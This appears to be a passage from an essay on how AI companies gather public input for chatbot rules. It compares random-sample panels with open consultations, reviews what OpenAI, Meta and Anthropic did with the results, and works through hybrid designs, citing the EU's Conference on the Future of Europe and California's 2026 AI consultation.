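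Deliberation can widen the gap between the panel and the public. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, reports that participants' views in the 2023 forum changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. If participants resembled the public at the start, they no longer did on those questions by the end.

Fishkin sees this change as the purpose of the exercise. An ordinary poll records what people think when they have hardly considered a subject, while a deliberative poll tries to find out what they would think if they had a good chance to consider it, which he calls the "considered judgement of the public". The woman therefore learns that people who started out like the public were mostly persuaded, so the arguments may be worth her time.

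That gives her a good reason to listen to the panel, but a much weaker one to obey it. Fishkin and Lafont are closer here than they may seem, because Lafont also accepts that mini-publics can inform and challenge public debate. Their disagreement matters most when someone proposes to make a mini-public's conclusions binding.

Revel and Pénigaud also warn against binding uses, for a different reason. They argue that a public has no single will to measure, so any method, whether a poll or a Polis conversation, produces just one of several reasonable pictures of it. They suggest two tests for such a picture. People should be able to recognise themselves in it, and contributors should have had a chance to reflect on their views in light of other people's. An ordinary poll can pass the first test but not the second. Deliberative polls do better on reflection but still limit people to the options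 they are given.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give assemblies chosen by lot much more power. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she treats selection by lottery as a form of democratic representation, like election. People already live under laws that a few hundred politicians wrote, so it can't be wrong in principle for a small group to decide for everyone. But voters can remove politicians at the next election, a control they don't have over a panel. Part of Landemore's answer is that the public should take turns serving, and that people who aren't serving should have other rights, such as proposing laws and forcing a referendum.

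Taking turns on a panel works better in a small town than in a large country. If the United States seated a new panel of 1,000 people every month for 50 years, it would fill 600,000 seats, enough for only about one in 400 of its adults. In a large country, legitimacy therefore has to come mostly from the rights of people outside the panel, such as the power to force a referendum. AI companies don't offer the public anything like that power over a chatbot's rules.

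### The argument for openness

The argument for open sign-up starts from a different idea of equality, that everyone bound by a rule has an equal claim to take part in making it. A closed list denies that claim to nearly everyone. With 1,002 seats for about 250 million American adults, even a perfect lottery would have given each of them about one chance in 250,000 of helping to write the public's constitution.

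Defenders of lotteries can reply that a lottery is a fair way to share something scarce. When a good school has more applicants than places, a lottery treats their equal claims equally. This argument is strong for deliberation, because a few hundred people at most can hold a serious discussion in one building. It is weaker for online voting or interviews. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people in a week, so an organiser that admits only 1,000 to a similar exercise has created much of the scarcity itself.

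The main difficulty with open sign-up is that participation is uneven. Everyone has the right to take part, but some people have less opportunity to do so. A retired engineer who enjoys arguing about chatbots may spend ten evenings on a consultation, while a care worker with two jobs never hears of it.

Voters also choose whether to take part, as people do in open sign-up, and most people still accept election results. But elections are publicised for weeks, offer a place to vote nearby, and give each person one vote however much free time they have. People who ignore a well-publicised vote have a weaker complaint about the result than people who never knew they could take part.

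Greater publicity would help, but volunteers still couldn't speak for the people who stayed away. If 1% of the population takes part in an open consultation and 70% of them want chatbots to give political opinions, they have a right to say so, but it doesn't follow that the other 99% should live with their preference. The argument for openness therefore supports a right to be heard better than it justifies letting a majority of participants decide.

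### Three difficult cases

Suppose a developer wants its voice assistant to treat three seconds of silence as the end of a request. The assistant would constantly interrupt people with a severe stammer. If they make up 0.1% of the population, a random panel of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and might approve the rule without anyone mentioning the problem.

Everyone had an equal chance of a seat, but people who stammer still have good reason to reject the rule, because nobody considered how it would affect them. Open sign-up would have let one of them explain. But if the organiser only counted votes, 80 objectors among 80,000 participants would still have lost. Somebody with the power to change the rule needs to hear their objection and answer it. Open sign-up makes it more likely that the objection is heard, but whether it gets an answer depends on the organiser.

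In another case, an open vote happens to match the population. Forty thousand people take part and 62% support a rule. A careful survey later finds the same level of support in the whole population.

Supporters of sampling will welcome the number, but they can't give the process much credit, because the same process might have produced 80%. Until the later survey, outsiders had no good reason to rely on the result. Supporters of openness would consider the vote just as legitimate if it had missed the public's view by 20 points, since the same people would have had the same right to take part. That position is hard to accept if the organiser presents the result as what the public wants. A group's resemblance to the population therefore matters most when the recruitment method gives people reason to expect it.

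Current practice is closest to a well-chosen panel whose recommendations the company may ignore. If the panel makes ten recommendations and the company adopts only the six it already liked, the final rules rest on the company's judgement, however good the sample was. An open process with 80,000 participants would have the same problem.

Making the result binding would bring back Lafont's objection, since a few strangers would then decide for everyone. It could also force a company to break the law or ignore a danger that the panel knew nothing about. The company could make a more modest commitment to publish the recommendations, answer each one with reasons, and let outsiders judge those answers. This wouldn't transfer power to the public, but it would make it harder for the company to quietly drop an inconvenient recommendation.

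### What people accept in practice

People who never took part also seem to care whether decision-makers follow a panel's advice. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2023) describes an online survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Political support was higher when a mini-public was involved than when elected representatives decided alone, provided the government fully adopted the mini-public's recommendations. When the government didn't adopt them, support was lower than when representatives decided alone.

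People may expect less of a technology company than of an elected government, so the effect could be smaller for AI rules. The study also can't show whether people would prefer a lottery to an open consultation. No experiment seems to have tested this for AI rules.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, political scientists' term for the willingness to accept a decision after being on the losing side. They recruited 181 US participants through Prolific to vote on three workplace proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Every participant then saw a simulated decision that went against their position.

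The researchers had about half of the participants first give a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, they showed about half of the participants a chart of how much other people supported each proposal, and let them click on a person to hear extracts from that person's interview. This produced four groups of 42 to 48 people, including one that only voted.

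Fulay and colleagues estimated the effects with this equation:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × interview + β₂ × chart + β₃ × (interview × chart) + controls

Interview is 1 for participants who were interviewed and 0 for the rest, and chart is 1 for those who saw the chart and 0 for the rest. β₁ is the effect of the interview on people who didn't see the chart, and β₂ is the effect of the chart on people who weren't interviewed. β₃ is how much the effect of either one changes when a person also gets the other. The controls include age, income, political orientation and initial support for the policies. The effects below are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread in people's answers.

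| Outcome | Chart alone | Interview alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was made | 0.77 | No clear effect |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | No clear effect |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Feeling that they had learned about the topic | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Being able to speak made people feel heard, but a chart showing how others voted and why did more to increase their trust in the process. The chart's effects on compliance and on feeling heard were less certain than its effect on trust, and it had no meaningful effect on support for the policies.

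The combination was less effective than these figures suggest. For trust, β₃ was −0.53, so the chart raised trust by only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted worse to losing. This could be a problem for organisers who ask participants for a lot of time and then reject their advice.

Unequal ways of taking part also caused resentment. One participant who could only vote said of those who had given interviews that speaking "gave meat to their vote". An organiser that adds an open consultation to a selected panel could face the same complaint if only panel members can explain their views.

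The experiment also shows that people can perceive a decision as legitimate when it lacks moral legitimacy. A model estimated the support shown on the chart from interviews, and its estimates matched people's stated positions 82% of the time on average. The researchers then chose which people to display so that the chart agreed with the decision they had staged. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. The experiment required this deception, but the chart raised trust in a decision that no real majority had made, and a company could do the same with its own chart.

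Everyone in the study had at least voted, so it provides little evidence about people who only learn of a decision afterwards. Its topics were workplace policies, and people may care less about a chatbot's rules than about their pay.

### What the companies did with the results

OpenAI has explained most clearly what it did with its participants' preferences. It sorted the proposed changes to its Model Spec into clarifications, where participants wanted what OpenAI had already intended, and changes of principle, where they wanted something different.

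One clarification OpenAI adopted concerned political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement, the old wording allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for an unspecified or broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

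OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that went further. Many participants wanted the chatbot to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI considered the risk of mass individual targeting too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it already intended to allow this, but postponed the change until it had done more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another summary of the announcement, gives the same account and adds that the company keeps final authority.

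The revised document followed within weeks. The 12 September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists "several other improvements based on public input" alongside new principles for AI agents and a change to the order of authority. The entries for later revisions, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, list no changes as based on public input. OpenAI still says it is investing in collective alignment.

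OpenAI had used public input before. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company said that early findings had influenced some of its changes, but that the studies were "not reflecting broad perspectives yet".

Participants had the most influence where OpenAI already agreed with them or where its wording was unclear. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content may have been right, since participants had judged single answers without considering mass targeting. But OpenAI could have explained that risk and asked them again. Because it didn't, the only grounds for accepting the refusal are the company's own reasons. OpenAI also acknowledges that a process with many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find those steps hard to interpret.

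Meta's account is much less specific. When it published the results of its 2023 forum in April 2024, Broxmeyer wrote that its teams had been reviewing the findings because they could help plan future work. She named no product or rule that had changed. Meta may have used the findings internally, and some of its later features may match what participants asked for, but a match wouldn't establish influence because Meta might have built those features anyway. For example, participants wanted chatbots to disclose when they draw on past conversations, which Meta had its own legal and commercial reasons to consider.

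Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions, and agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. It has made no similar promise about its Community Forums, which it describes as a complement to advice from experts and others.

Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that runs the forums, argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and that policymakers should create incentives for public deliberation. Her lab would probably benefit from such a policy, but she has firsthand experience of these exercises and doesn't claim that the existing ones have given the public a secure role in companies' decisions.

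Anthropic trained a research model on the public constitution from its 2023 panel, but the panel had much less effect on the Claude models that people use. In its model card for Claude 3 (2024), Anthropic reported that it had added one principle from this research, on respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The company had described the project as "very preliminary", so it had not promised to adopt the rest.

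In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 84-page constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors. Its acknowledgements cover Anthropic staff and external reviewers but mention no public panel. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen external reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official.

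In Steingrüber and Baum's terms, this is much closer to an epistocratic approach than a democratic one. Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, one of the reviewers, says Anthropic has been open about this. The company doesn't claim the document is a constitution in the legal sense, "flowing from the governed". On its website, Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it.

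*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* criticises the constitution for placing Anthropic above the businesses and individuals who use Claude. It also argues that such a thorough document appears to settle questions that the public should still be debating. The first criticism is fair if the company's authority needs the consent of the people affected. The second is less convincing, because critics can find more to dispute in a detailed published text than in an unpublished one. Anthropic also lets anyone reuse the text without permission, so a rival developer or a citizens' assembly could start from it and change whatever it disliked.

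Critics have no power to change Anthropic's own version. An article on the legal website Lawfare notes that the constitution seems to invite review by users and the public, but that it is unclear whether reviewers will have real authority to amend it. At a Harvard event in September 2026, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, suggested a possible competition to find cases where Claude breaks its constitution. The findings could help Anthropic refine its guidance, but entrants would be testing whether Claude follows the rules and would have no say in what the rules should be.

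## Designs that combine open entry with a random sample

Outsiders would be well suited to a competition to find cases where Claude breaks its constitution, because one person is enough to spot a problem, however they heard about the competition. But estimating how many people want a particular solution requires a sample of the public. An organiser can therefore open one stage of a process to everyone and restrict another to a random sample. There are four main ways to do this, and each leaves a different weakness.

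### Open proposals, then a sampled vote

The organiser invites anyone to propose a rule, merges duplicates, removes spam and publishes a shortlist. A random sample of the public then votes on the shortlist, and only the sample's votes count.

A single person can put an issue before the public this way, while 5,000 campaign supporters can't outvote everyone else, because hardly any of them will be in the sample. But somebody still has to make the shortlist. If n people each vote on v proposals, and each proposal needs m votes, the number of proposals the vote can cover is:

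K = n × v / m

If 1,000 people each vote on 20 proposals, and each proposal needs 400 votes for a margin of error of about 5 points, the vote can cover 50 proposals (K = 50). If the open call attracts 200 different proposals, three-quarters of them will not reach the vote.

Choosing the 50 most popular proposals would let the best-organised groups decide the shortlist. Drawing 50 at random would give each proposal a 25% chance, but a campaign could improve its odds by submitting the same idea in different words. If 20 versions got past the reviewers, the campaign could expect five places on the shortlist and would have a more than 99% chance of getting at least one. A small panel chosen by lot, like East Belgium's council, could pick the shortlist instead and would probably notice the copies.

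### A chatbot rule on politics

Suppose a developer uses this design to decide how its chatbot should handle political questions. In four weeks it receives 6,000 submissions. Members of a campaign group send 2,400 of them, all asking that the chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

Reviewers merge the submissions into 300 proposals, combining the campaign's 2,400 messages into one. The developer then rejects 100 proposals as out of scope, including one to ban political parties from buying advertisements in the chatbot, which it considers a business matter. The developer publishes each rejected proposal with the reason for rejecting it, so outsiders can at least see what was removed.

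A panel of 24 people chosen by lot reduces the remaining 200 proposals to 12. The developer then invites adults at random from a list of postal addresses until 1,000 have agreed to vote. Each of them marks every rule as acceptable or unacceptable, after seeing how the chatbot would answer "Should the minimum wage go up?" under that rule. The invented results for three of the rules are:

| Proposed rule | Share of open submissions | Acceptable to the sample |
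|---|---|---|
| Refuse to discuss politics | 40% | 24% |
| Give an opinion if the user asks for one | 14% | 38% |
| Set out the main arguments without giving an opinion | 11% | 73% |

The campaign got its rule onto the ballot, but the rule lost. The margin of error for the winning rule is about 3 points, though people who declined the invitation might have voted differently.

The form of the ballot can change which rule wins. Suppose each person could choose only one rule, and the shortlist contained three versions of the rule about setting out arguments. If 48% of the sample preferred some version of it and split evenly, each version would get 16%. A refusal rule with 20% could then win, although most people find it unacceptable. A developer that wanted this result could get it by not merging the three versions.

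| Step | Where a campaign could enter | Where the developer could filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open submission | Sending one idea in many different wordings | Advertising the call mainly to its own customers |
| Merging and screening | Getting copies past the reviewers | Calling a proposal out of scope, or changing its meaning in a merger |
| Shortlist | Lobbying the 24 panel members | Choosing what the panel reads |
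| Sampled vote | Advertising to the whole public, including the sample | Writing unattractive example answers for rules it dislikes |
| Adoption | Putting public pressure on the developer | Postponing or rewriting the winning rule |

A vote by a random sample can also defeat a proposal that matters a great deal to a few people. Users living under a repressive government might ask that the chatbot never guess anyone's political views. Most of the sample may never have worried about this, so voters should see each proposal's text and the reasons submitted with it.

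### The Conference on the Future of Europe

The European Union also combined an open website with randomly selected panels, in the Conference on the Future of Europe. Its Parliament, Council and Commission ran the conference in 2021 and 2022 to ask what people wanted from the EU.

The website opened on 19 April 2021 and stayed open throughout the Conference, according to the research company Kantar Public (2022). Any EU citizen could post ideas in any of the 24 official languages, and endorse or comment on other people's. Civil society groups and public authorities could also take part in the Conference (Rosa, 2022, *The Conference on the Future of Europe, UE*), so campaign groups could participate openly. People posted roughly 17,000 ideas.

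According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Conference on the Future of Europe*, the organisers selected 800 panel members at random from across the EU and divided them into four groups of 200. Each group had its own subjects, so no question went to all 800. Even a perfectly random group of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The organisers also reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, far more than their share of the population. This gave young people a strong voice but made a simple count of a panel's votes a poor estimate of European opinion.

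Analysts grouped the ideas from the website by theme and summarized them in reports for the panels and the plenary, a larger assembly made up mostly of politicians and other representatives. Some condensing was unavoidable, because even if the four panels had divided the 17,000 ideas among them, each would have had over 4,000 to read. At one minute per idea, that would have taken about 70 hours, far more than the panels' three weekend sessions allowed.

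The panels then wrote their own recommendations instead of voting on each of the website's ideas. The analysts could therefore leave out an idea when condensing the submissions, or a panel could ignore it, and its author might never learn which had happened. In the chatbot example, by contrast, every shortlisted proposal is put to a vote, and a reason is published for each rejection.

The plenary debated input from the panels, the website and the events, according to Democracy Technologies. Random selection gave the four European panels some claim to speak for the public, but their members held only 80 of the plenary's 449 seats. The Conference ended in May 2022 with 49 proposals, and the EU institutions that had organised it decided what to do with them.

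The Commission's own Joint Research Centre evaluated the website in its *Report on harnessing innovation on online deliberation*. The centre calls the website a crucial tool for maximising participation, accessibility and transparency, but also describes several challenges in putting it into practice. It was not a neutral judge because, according to the European Commission, it had contributed to the Conference's overall design and helped to assess which software the website should use.

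Wide participation also doesn't mean that the website influenced the panel. An evaluator could test this by tracing each panel recommendation back to the digests and checking whether the panel had raised the idea before reading them. If most recommendations would have been the same without the website, then it had little effect on the result, even though it gave people somewhere to speak.

The Commission has continued to use random selection. Its *Share your views and help shape EU policies* describes later panels of about 150 people each, with members from all 27 EU countries. About 1,300 people have taken part, discussing subjects such as tackling hatred and making democracy more resilient.

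### A lottery among volunteers

Random invitation is expensive because most people decline. An organiser can save money by advertising an open call and holding a balanced lottery among those who sign up.

The volunteers are then people who heard about the call and were interested, rather than people invited at random. The lottery, like reweighting an open pool, can correct only for traits the organiser has measured.

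Quotas can even give a campaign more seats than a plain lottery would. Suppose 8,000 people volunteer for an assembly of 100, and a campaign group has recruited 400 of them, all students under 30. A plain lottery would give the campaign about five seats. If the organiser reserves 20 seats for people under 30, and only 1,000 of the volunteers are that young, the campaign can expect eight.

In 2026, California asked residents about AI through an open call followed by a lottery. Engaged California, the state's programme for online public deliberation, had earlier consulted state employees and people affected by the Los Angeles fires. The AI exercise was its first to invite every resident.

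Anyone in California could fill in a questionnaire from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* explains that people described how AI was affecting their work and the economy, and what they thought the government should do. They could also ask to be considered for live small-group discussions. The office then chose participants by lottery from those who had asked, and the questionnaire answers shaped what the groups discussed.

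*Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, described the discussion group in advance as "random and representative". A lottery among volunteers is random, but it can't make them representative of people who never saw the questionnaire.

Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part in the questionnaire and discussions combined, or roughly one in 11,000 of the state's adults. An invitation to everyone therefore doesn't necessarily produce a large group. The combined total also doesn't show how many people joined the discussions.

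The governor's office announced the results on 13 October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the most support were making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. None of these is mainly about jobs, although the questionnaire was about work. Participants seem to have used the open questions to raise broader concerns, which a fixed list of employment policies wouldn't have allowed.

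State staff still had considerable influence over the results. Government Technology reports that they used a language model to identify themes in the comments, and to sort and summarise the comments for the final report. A mistake in identifying themes could carry over into the live discussions, because these took their topics from the questionnaire.

The state did not have to follow the results either. A May executive order directed its departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", so the departments can decide what is practicable. The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) would make the programme permanent, add reporting requirements, and give the legislature and a senior state official a role in choosing topics, but its summary mentions no such role for residents.

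The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose California branch helps to develop the programme, had praised the first pilot for responding quickly to people's needs. It also listed representativeness, deeper deliberation and accountability as issues to deal with before the programme expanded. The lottery and small-group discussions addressed deliberation more directly than representativeness.

### Open comment on a panel's draft

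A closed sample can also go first and draft a rule, which the organiser publishes with the members' reasons. Anyone may comment for, say, six weeks. The organiser then has to answer every distinct objection in public, however many people raised it, and the sample meets again to vote on changes. No AI developer seems to have tried this whole sequence. US agencies also invite comments on draft regulations, but officials write those drafts.

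Suppose an American panel proposes that a chatbot always give the positions of both main parties, and a user in the Netherlands points out that her parliament has more than a dozen parties. No Dutch person could have served on the panel, but her comment is enough to show that the rule needs rewording.

Having people outside the panel respond to a draft corrects for the panel's blind spots and lets them see its reasons. But somebody else has still chosen the subject. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't be on sale at all can say so, though the panel may have no power to act on that.

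A campaign can't win by sending more copies of an objection, though it can slow the organiser down. If 20,000 comments contain 150 distinct objections and each reply takes half an hour, the replies take 75 hours, plus the time to find the 150 objections. The organiser might also merge an awkward objection with a weaker one and answer only the weaker one.

The second vote is important because a developer that could amend the draft alone might pick out the comments it agreed with and present its own changes as a response to the public. But reconvening the panel costs money, and some members won't return. A developer could also meet a duty to answer by writing only "We considered this and disagree", so an outside reviewer should be able to send back replies that give no reasons.

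### Running both and comparing them

The organiser can also ask a random sample and anyone who visits an open website the same question, in the same words and at the same time. Suppose 52% of a sample of 1,000 support a rule, compared with 62% of 25,000 open participants. The sample's margin of error is about 3 points, so a 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

A campaign could have caused it. If campaign members all support the rule and everyone else on the website thinks like the public, the campaign's share of participants, c, follows from:

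open support = c + (1 − c) × sample support

c = (0.62 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.21

About 5,200 campaign members would therefore explain the gap. But the same gap could also arise without a campaign if supporters were 1.5 times as likely as opponents to visit the website. The two percentages fit both explanations, though the times of the votes may help distinguish them. Several thousand votes for the rule in the two days after a campaign's email would point to the campaign, while a steady lead from the first day would point to ordinary self-selection.

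A small gap between the two groups' answers is weak evidence that the open participants resemble the public, because a campaign against the rule might cancel out enthusiasm for it among ordinary volunteers. Open participants who closely match the public on one question may also differ from it on the next.

Answers from the website and the random sample can be compared only if the questions match, and the questions in Anthropic's interviews and survey didn't. The comparison also fails if the sample deliberates and the website's visitors don't. In that case, the organiser should use the answers the sample gave before deliberating.

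Running both costs more than running either alone, and it lets the organiser choose between two results. A developer that wants to allow political opinions could quote the website's 62% this year and the sample's figure next year, depending on which suits it. It can prevent suspicion of this by announcing beforehand that it will use the sample to measure public support and the website's comments to find objections and reasons. Revel and Pénigaud compare such pictures of public opinion to compasses, which indicate a direction without prescribing a route. If the two results disagree, the developer has a reason to find out who is missing from each group before it writes the rule.
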